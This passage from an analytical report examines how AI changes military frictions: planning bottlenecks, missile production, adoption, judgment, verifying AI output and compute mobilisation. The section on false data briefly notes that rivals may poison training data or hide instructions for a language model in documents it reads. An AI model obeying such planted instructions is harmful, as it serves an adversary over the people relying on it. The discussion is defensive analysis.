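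B may also be able to show A the right program and secretly run another. That would earn B 4 instead of 3, so A should not trust the code it sees. Suppose an inspection before either side acts catches a substitution with probability d, and both sides build up if it does. Cheating then yields 4 − 2d on average, so honesty is at least as good if d is one half or more. Program equilibrium therefore still needs verification, though the checks can be imperfect.

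Even honest programs do not determine how the two sides split the gains. Tennenholtz proved that programs can sustain any outcome that gives each side at least what it could secure alone, which is 2 here. In one such outcome, both sides hold back 60% of the time and A alone builds up the other 40%, so A averages 3.4 and B averages 2.2. Each side would like to lock in the version that favors it. If both do so before seeing the other's choice, their programs do not match and the race goes ahead. Similarly, when Cobben and colleagues had language models play Chicken, binding contracts led to more collisions.

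A program can deter unfair demands without refusing them all. In Fearon's example, two states divide $100 and war is worth $30 to each. Suppose A's program always accepts an even split, but accepts a demand for $60 only 60% of the time and otherwise fights. Demanding $60 then brings B an average of 0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 30 = $48, less than the $50 it would get by demanding half. If B reads this program before choosing its own, it has no reason to demand more than half. If B has already committed to demanding $60, however, the two states go to war 40% of the time.

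## Frictions that remain or grow

Suppose a naval build-up takes five years, one of which is spent on planning. If AI made planning instant, the build-up would still take four years, so it would be only 1.25 times as fast. This is an example of Amdahl's law, from computer engineering. If planning takes a share f of the total time and AI makes planning s times as fast, the whole build-up becomes 1/(1 − f + f/s) times as fast.

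| Planning's share of the time | Planning ten times as fast | Planning instant |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.22 | 1.25 |
| 50% | 1.82 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.57 | 5 |

When planning is 20% of the work, even an instant planner saves little more time than one that is ten times as fast. Espionage is closer to the bottom row. The formula assumes that the steps happen one after another and that the plan doesn't affect how long the later ones take. In practice a good plan may save time later, for example if it calls for a ship that an existing yard can build. But most of the other four years are spent making things and getting an organisation to use them.

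### How long a missile takes

*Rebuilding U.S. Missile Inventory*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, divides the wait for the JASSM, an air-launched cruise missile in the 2027 US defence budget, into three stages: about six months for the Pentagon to sign a contract, another 36 until the first missile arrives, and 11 more for the rest of the order. If AI eliminated the contracting time, the total would fall from 53 months to 47.

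American forces fired more than 1,000 Tomahawk cruise missiles at Iran. The Pentagon had bought an average of 86 a year over the previous decade, and Raytheon has recently built fewer than 200 a year, so CSIS expects the stock to recover only in late 2030. American forces also fired more than 1,100 JASSM cruise missiles, but the Air Force had been buying nearly 500 a year, so deliveries from earlier orders should replace them within about a year. A state that kept its production lines busy before a crisis can therefore rebuild its stocks much sooner than one that only has better planners.

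Extra money shortens these delays only slowly. Lead times for critical weapons range from about two to more than four years, according to a later CSIS report covered by Stars and Stripes (2026). Admiral Samuel Paparo, the US commander in the Indo-Pacific, told lawmakers in April that manufacturers would need one to two years to scale up (Fox News' *Vance pushes back on report of stockpile concerns*). The biggest constraint is solid rocket motors, according to Gulf News' *Trump says the US is 'building more weapons than ever'*. AI might help engineers design a motor that is easier to make, but a new motor plant still needs buildings, machine tools and trained workers.

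Part of the delay comes from poor planning. In November 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, found that the Pentagon has no overall plan linking munitions production and funding to its requirements. John (2026) adds in *America's missile stockpiles will take years to rebuild after Iran* that no office has the authority to carry out such a plan. A council the Pentagon created in July 2025 to speed up missile production still had no signed charter 16 months later. AI could probably draft the missing plan in days, but it can't give an office power over the army, navy and air force, each of which manages its own stockpile.

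Faster planning can also make a shortage worse. If software such as Maven finds targets faster than factories can replace the missiles fired at them, a state runs out of missiles sooner. A government that expects this may avoid a long war or gamble on a short one.

### Getting armed forces to use AI

Ships and aircraft take longer than missiles. GAO reported in July 2026 that the average time to deliver a major weapon capability had risen to more than 12 years. The Pentagon's faster route is meant to take five years, but some programmes started on it with technology that was not ready. Five years is far too slow for AI, because a force that chose a language model in 2021 and received it in 2026 would have a model from before ChatGPT. GAO blames policies that don't base all weapon programmes on the step-by-step development that leading companies use.

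After buying AI, armed forces still have to learn how to use it. Richard Danzig told Pruet and colleagues that AI's effect on the military depends mostly on how well the military absorbs it, and less on the technology itself. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger now at the Center for a New American Security, makes a similar argument in an interview with the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez. He points out that AI accounts for only about 1% of the US defence budget, and calls the rivalry with China an "adoption competition" rather than an arms race. In most past changes in tactics, he says, working out how to use a new weapon mattered more than having it first. Armed forces are slow to work this out partly because they can't be sure what works until they fight.

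*Artificial Intelligence Enabled Military Decision Making Process* argues that armed forces must also adapt their training, organisation, infrastructure and doctrine, the official guidance on how to fight. Under US Army doctrine, for example, a headquarters should spend at most a third of the time before an operation on its own planning and leave the rest to the units below it. If 36 hours are available, instant planning at headquarters would free at most 12 of them. The units could plan faster too, but they would still need time to rehearse and move.

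Legal checks take time for good reasons. A 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions obliges most states to examine whether a new weapon is lawful. The Pentagon's 2012 policy on autonomous weapons required senior officials to approve some systems before development and again before fielding. A missile design may need to be reviewed only once, but it is less clear how often to review an AI model that its developer updates every few months. Private suppliers can also set their own limits. CNAS (2026) notes that autonomous weapons were one of the issues in a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic.

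Evidence on the speed of adoption is mixed. *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, has said the department historically under-deployed AI and should now integrate it across its workforce. CNAS expects armed forces to adopt AI agents over the next few years, for work ranging from maintenance to cyberattacks. Maven shows that the Pentagon can make AI central to a war, but the project began in 2017, nine years before the attack on Iran.

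### Does war remove these delays?

One reply is that these delays occur in peacetime, and that a state in danger will find ways around them. Ukraine is the best test of this. *Giant Killer* (Gorodnichenko, Koziuk and Sologoub, 2026) reports that Ukraine made barely 1,000 drones in 2022, the year of Russia's full-scale invasion, and three million in 2025, with seven million planned for 2026. More than 500 companies make them, and constant contact between producers and army units lets new designs reach the front within months or even weeks. Since June 2025, brigades have been able to order equipment through an online platform.

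Drone deliveries have continued to grow this year. In October Ukraine's defence ministry said that its procurement agency had received almost 3.7 times as many drones as in the same period of 2025 (Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (2026); a multiple of 3.7 is a rise of 270%, not the headline's 370%). Training can also speed up. Russia has cut drone operators' training from three months to two, according to Ukrainian officials cited in Portal Obronny's *Bezzałogowy wyścig zbrojeń. Rosja planuje wyprodukować 7 mln dronów* (2026).

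Ukraine's experience shows that a determined government can remove much of the friction in procurement, training and doctrine. It is weaker evidence about production, because small drones are unusually easy to make. Some Ukrainian producers assemble them in kitchens and garages from parts bought on AliExpress, a Chinese shopping site. Patriot interceptors are much harder to make. The United States was also at war in 2026 and spent enormous sums on missiles, yet the Patriots it requested for 2027 will not start arriving until May 2029.

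AI also doesn't explain most of Ukraine's progress. The country expanded production because it was short of ammunition, and units could tell producers within days what had failed. A peacetime force with the same software would lack that feedback. Rivalry without war seems to speed up weapons programs much less, since the average time to field a major American weapon has passed 12 years despite open competition with China.

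War speeds up the other side as well, and when friction falls for both sides, neither can keep an advantage for long. Russia often copies Ukrainian designs and plans more than seven million attack drones for 2026. In UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's Drone War Is Changing Every Few Months*, Ukraine's military warns that it has to innovate faster to survive.

### Why cheaper prediction makes judgment more valuable

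Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020) argue in *Artificial Intelligence in War* that AI makes some human work scarcer and more important. They divide a decision into data, prediction, judgment and action. Prediction means using data to fill in missing information, such as whether a truck in a photograph carries a missile. Judgment means deciding how good or bad each possible outcome would be. Machine learning makes prediction easier, which raises demand for whatever is used with it, just as cheaper bread raises demand for butter.

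An AI might give a 70% chance that a truck is carrying a missile. If hitting a civilian truck would be exactly as bad as letting a missile escape, an officer should attack whenever the chance is above 50%. If hitting civilians would be four times as bad, the chance has to be above 80%, so the officer should hold fire at 70%. The prediction is the same in both cases, and someone has to judge how much worse one mistake is than the other. An army that gets 1,000 such predictions a day instead of ten has to make many more of these judgments.

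A commander can sometimes settle the question in advance with a rule for every truck, and machines can then apply it. Where circumstances vary too much for a rule, Goldfarb and Lindsay expect more junior officers to make political and moral choices. They sort military tasks by how much data there is and how hard the judgment is:

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| Clear judgment | Logistics and administration: machines have the advantage | Targeting: automation is risky |
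| Difficult judgment | Intelligence and planning: people work with machines | Strategy and command: people have the advantage |

A rival can make a task less suited to AI. If software becomes good at recognising tanks, the rival can hide its tanks, feed the software false data or park the tanks beside a hospital, where attacking them would be controversial. Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022), in *Prediction and Judgment*, therefore expect uncertainty and controversy to persist in wars fought with AI. Their earlier essay suggests that such wars may be longer and less decisive, contrary to the common view that AI will make war faster.

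### When models also plan and advise

Goldfarb and Lindsay wrote before language models could draft a campaign plan or recommend one plan over another. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that systems which plan, act and learn by themselves are taking over the judgment that earlier economists reserved for people. If so, judgment may become as easy to obtain as prediction.

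The military evidence so far supports Goldfarb and Lindsay, though not decisively. In MA-Bench, models did worst on requirements that called for a judgment not stated in any document. A planner at US Forces Japan who has used language models in real campaign planning writes in War on the Rocks that they greatly reduced the time and effort of producing a coherent draft. But plans usually fail because nobody decides which goal takes priority when they can't all be met, and the models did not resolve that. An article in Military Strategy Magazine, drawing on experiments at the US Army War College, expresses doubt that language models alone will suit operational and strategic planning in the near term.

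Some of this will change as models improve. A model can already rank two goals if a planner asks it to, and may explain its ranking better than a tired officer would. But the number four in the truck example is the weight a government gives to civilians relative to missiles, and a model can't find that number by reasoning better if the government hasn't decided on it. If the model supplies its own number, it is making policy, and because its answer can change from one run to the next, officers couldn't be sure which policy they were getting.

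Goldfarb and Lindsay's argument is therefore more convincing as a claim about authority over decisions than about what machines can do. People may delegate more judgment to machines than Goldfarb and Lindsay expected. Their point about data has held up better, because a rival has the same reasons to feed misleading data to a sophisticated model as to a simple one.

### The cost of checking

Catalini and colleagues think AI makes verifying answers, rather than producing them, the limit on useful work. In their model, automating a task keeps getting cheaper as computing power and knowledge grow, while the cost of verifying the result depends on people's time. They call the set of tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive to check the "runaway risk zone".

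The time spent checking limits how much AI can speed up planning, as the bottleneck formula shows. Suppose a planner needs 60 minutes to write an option and a colleague needs ten to check it. If AI writes the option instantly, the work takes ten minutes instead of 70, so it is seven times as fast. But checking may take 30 minutes if the errors are subtle and nobody has learned the problem by writing the option themselves. The work is then only about 2.3 times as fast, and a faster AI would not improve that.

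AI output is much harder to check for some tasks than for others. Catalini and colleagues point out that AI spread first where people can verify the output in seconds, as with chat, images and short pieces of code. *From Reliability to Fit* makes a similar distinction between military uses. If a classifier labels a vehicle as a tank, operators can, at least in principle, find out whether it was right and retrain it if it was wrong. A language model's analysis of an enemy's plans is harder to check, because it may be impossible to tell whether the advice was good even after the battle.

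Having a second AI check a plan helps less if it shares the first one's blind spots. Suppose the first check misses 10% of faulty plans. If the second is equally good and independent, only 1% get through both. If it misses four-fifths of what the first missed, 8% get through, and a commander who assumed the checks were independent would underestimate that share by a factor of eight. Catalini and colleagues warn that AI checks of this kind create false confidence. They help most when the second system uses different data or methods, or tests the plan against something outside the model, such as a fuel simulation.

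Competition makes it more tempting to skip checking AI output. Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, asked how the United States should respond if rivals' machines made bad decisions but made them faster. Catalini and colleagues describe the same pressure on companies, which keep the gains from unchecked AI while others bear part of the harm. In war, the people harmed may be civilians, as at Minab. Defense One (2026) found little evidence that the Pentagon monitors how AI tools affect their users. A former senior officer who had worked on deploying AI in combat suggested that the urgency of deployment might be why. He also said that commanders in any conflict soon want more targets than were on the original list.

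The number of people who can check AI's work may also shrink. Junior officers learn to recognise a bad plan partly by writing plans, and if AI takes over that work, fewer of them will be able to review its output in ten years. Catalini and colleagues call this the missing junior loop. They also suggest that AI can remedy this by giving trainees far more simulated practice than they get now. Both effects are predictions from theory, and which is larger may depend on whether armed forces pay for training when they no longer need junior officers to write plans.

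### False data and too much material

Rivals can deliberately make checking harder. A state may plant false records where a rival collects its training data, or hide instructions for a language model in a document the model will read. CNAS describes general-purpose models as vulnerable to hacking and manipulation and prone to new kinds of failure. Sending a rival too much material to check is easier than manipulating its system precisely, which is difficult because the attacker needs to know something about that system.

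Fake documents add to analysts' work, as decoys do, but a rival can produce far more of them. Suppose software filters out 99% of an agency's irrelevant documents, leaving analysts 19 documents to read each day, nine of them important. If a rival adds 9,000 plausible fakes a day and the software catches 99% of those too, analysts must read about 109 documents to find the same nine.

An intelligence agency can also flood itself with false information. In the 1980s the Soviet Union ran a programme called VRYAN to predict an American surprise attack from signs such as blood bank stocks and leaders' movements. Scharre says the KGB judged its officers on how much they reported, so the officers filled the system with bogus information. An AI that read their reports faster would have reached the wrong conclusion sooner. Nobody could have tested its warnings properly either, because there were no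 past American surprise attacks on the Soviet Union to compare them with.

### Computing power as a new constraint

Work that moves from staff officers to AI needs chips and electricity. Pruet and colleagues estimate that the United States has more than five million chips dedicated to AI, enough to produce several times the text of all the books ever written in a single day's operation. But a hard problem can use a great deal of computing power, because models can solve many tasks only by reasoning for longer. In a crisis, planners, intelligence analysts and cyber defenders would all want that power at once.

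Pruet and colleagues propose two measures of the AI capacity a country could draw on. National Inference Compute is the rate at which the country can keep producing AI output of a given quality. Compute Mobilization Latency is the time between a government's decision to use computing power for a national purpose and that power becoming available. The researchers distinguish the two because a country may have many chips in private hands and still be slow to put them to military use.

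Suppose country A can produce 100 units of AI work a day but needs 30 days to mobilise, while country B can produce only 40 but needs two days. After 30 days, B has done 1,120 units of work and A none. A catches up around day 49. Doubling A's computing power would bring that forward to day 37, and cutting its mobilisation time to ten days would bring it forward to about day 15. In a short crisis, arranging contracts and security clearances in advance can therefore matter more than having extra chips.

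Nobody knows yet how much a larger supply of computing power helps. Pruet and colleagues ask whether a country with ten times a rival's computing power would make scientific discoveries decisively faster, but leave the question open. In MA-Bench, letting models reason for longer barely improved their briefs. Extra computing helps most when a system can test many candidates against a clear standard, as in a search for software flaws, and least when the system lacks information about a rival.

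### The main frictions compared

In the table, strong evidence means repeated measurements, moderate evidence means a few measurements or a close comparison, and weak evidence means mostly theory or argument.

| Friction | Direction with AI | Evidence | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting tactical options | Falls sharply | Strong on speed, moderate on quality | Forces with well-prepared data, in attack and defence |
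| Making sense of a confused situation | Falls somewhat | Moderate | Staffs that look for what a draft leaves out |
| Seeing large physical build-ups | Falls | Moderate | States that can buy images, and rivals who want to show restraint |
| Seeing progress in software and research | Rises | Weak | States that want to hide their progress |
| Judging a warning in a crisis | Could fall or rise | Weak | States whose forces can survive a first strike |
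| Checking an AI agreement | May fall, if tools protect secrets | Weak | States that want a limit and have little to hide |
| Writing persuasive messages | Falls sharply | Strong | Campaigns of every kind |
| Getting people to read and act on them | Falls a little | Strong in experiments, weak for real campaigns | Whoever controls a popular chatbot |
| Finding terms for a deal | Falls | Moderate for private disputes, weak for states | Both sides, and especially the one with the better agent |
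| Making promises believable | Little change, though signals based on effort get weaker | Strong for job markets, weak for states | States with a long record of keeping agreements |
| Producing missiles and ships | Little change | Moderate | States with full stocks and busy factories |
| Getting armed forces to adopt AI | Little change in peace; war lowers it | Moderate | Forces at war, and those that reorganise early |
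| Obtaining reliable data and clear judgment | Rises | Moderate | States that are good at deception, or at resisting it |
| Checking AI output | Rises | Moderate | In the short run, those willing to skip it |
| Securing computing power | New | Weak | States with many chips that they can mobilise quickly |
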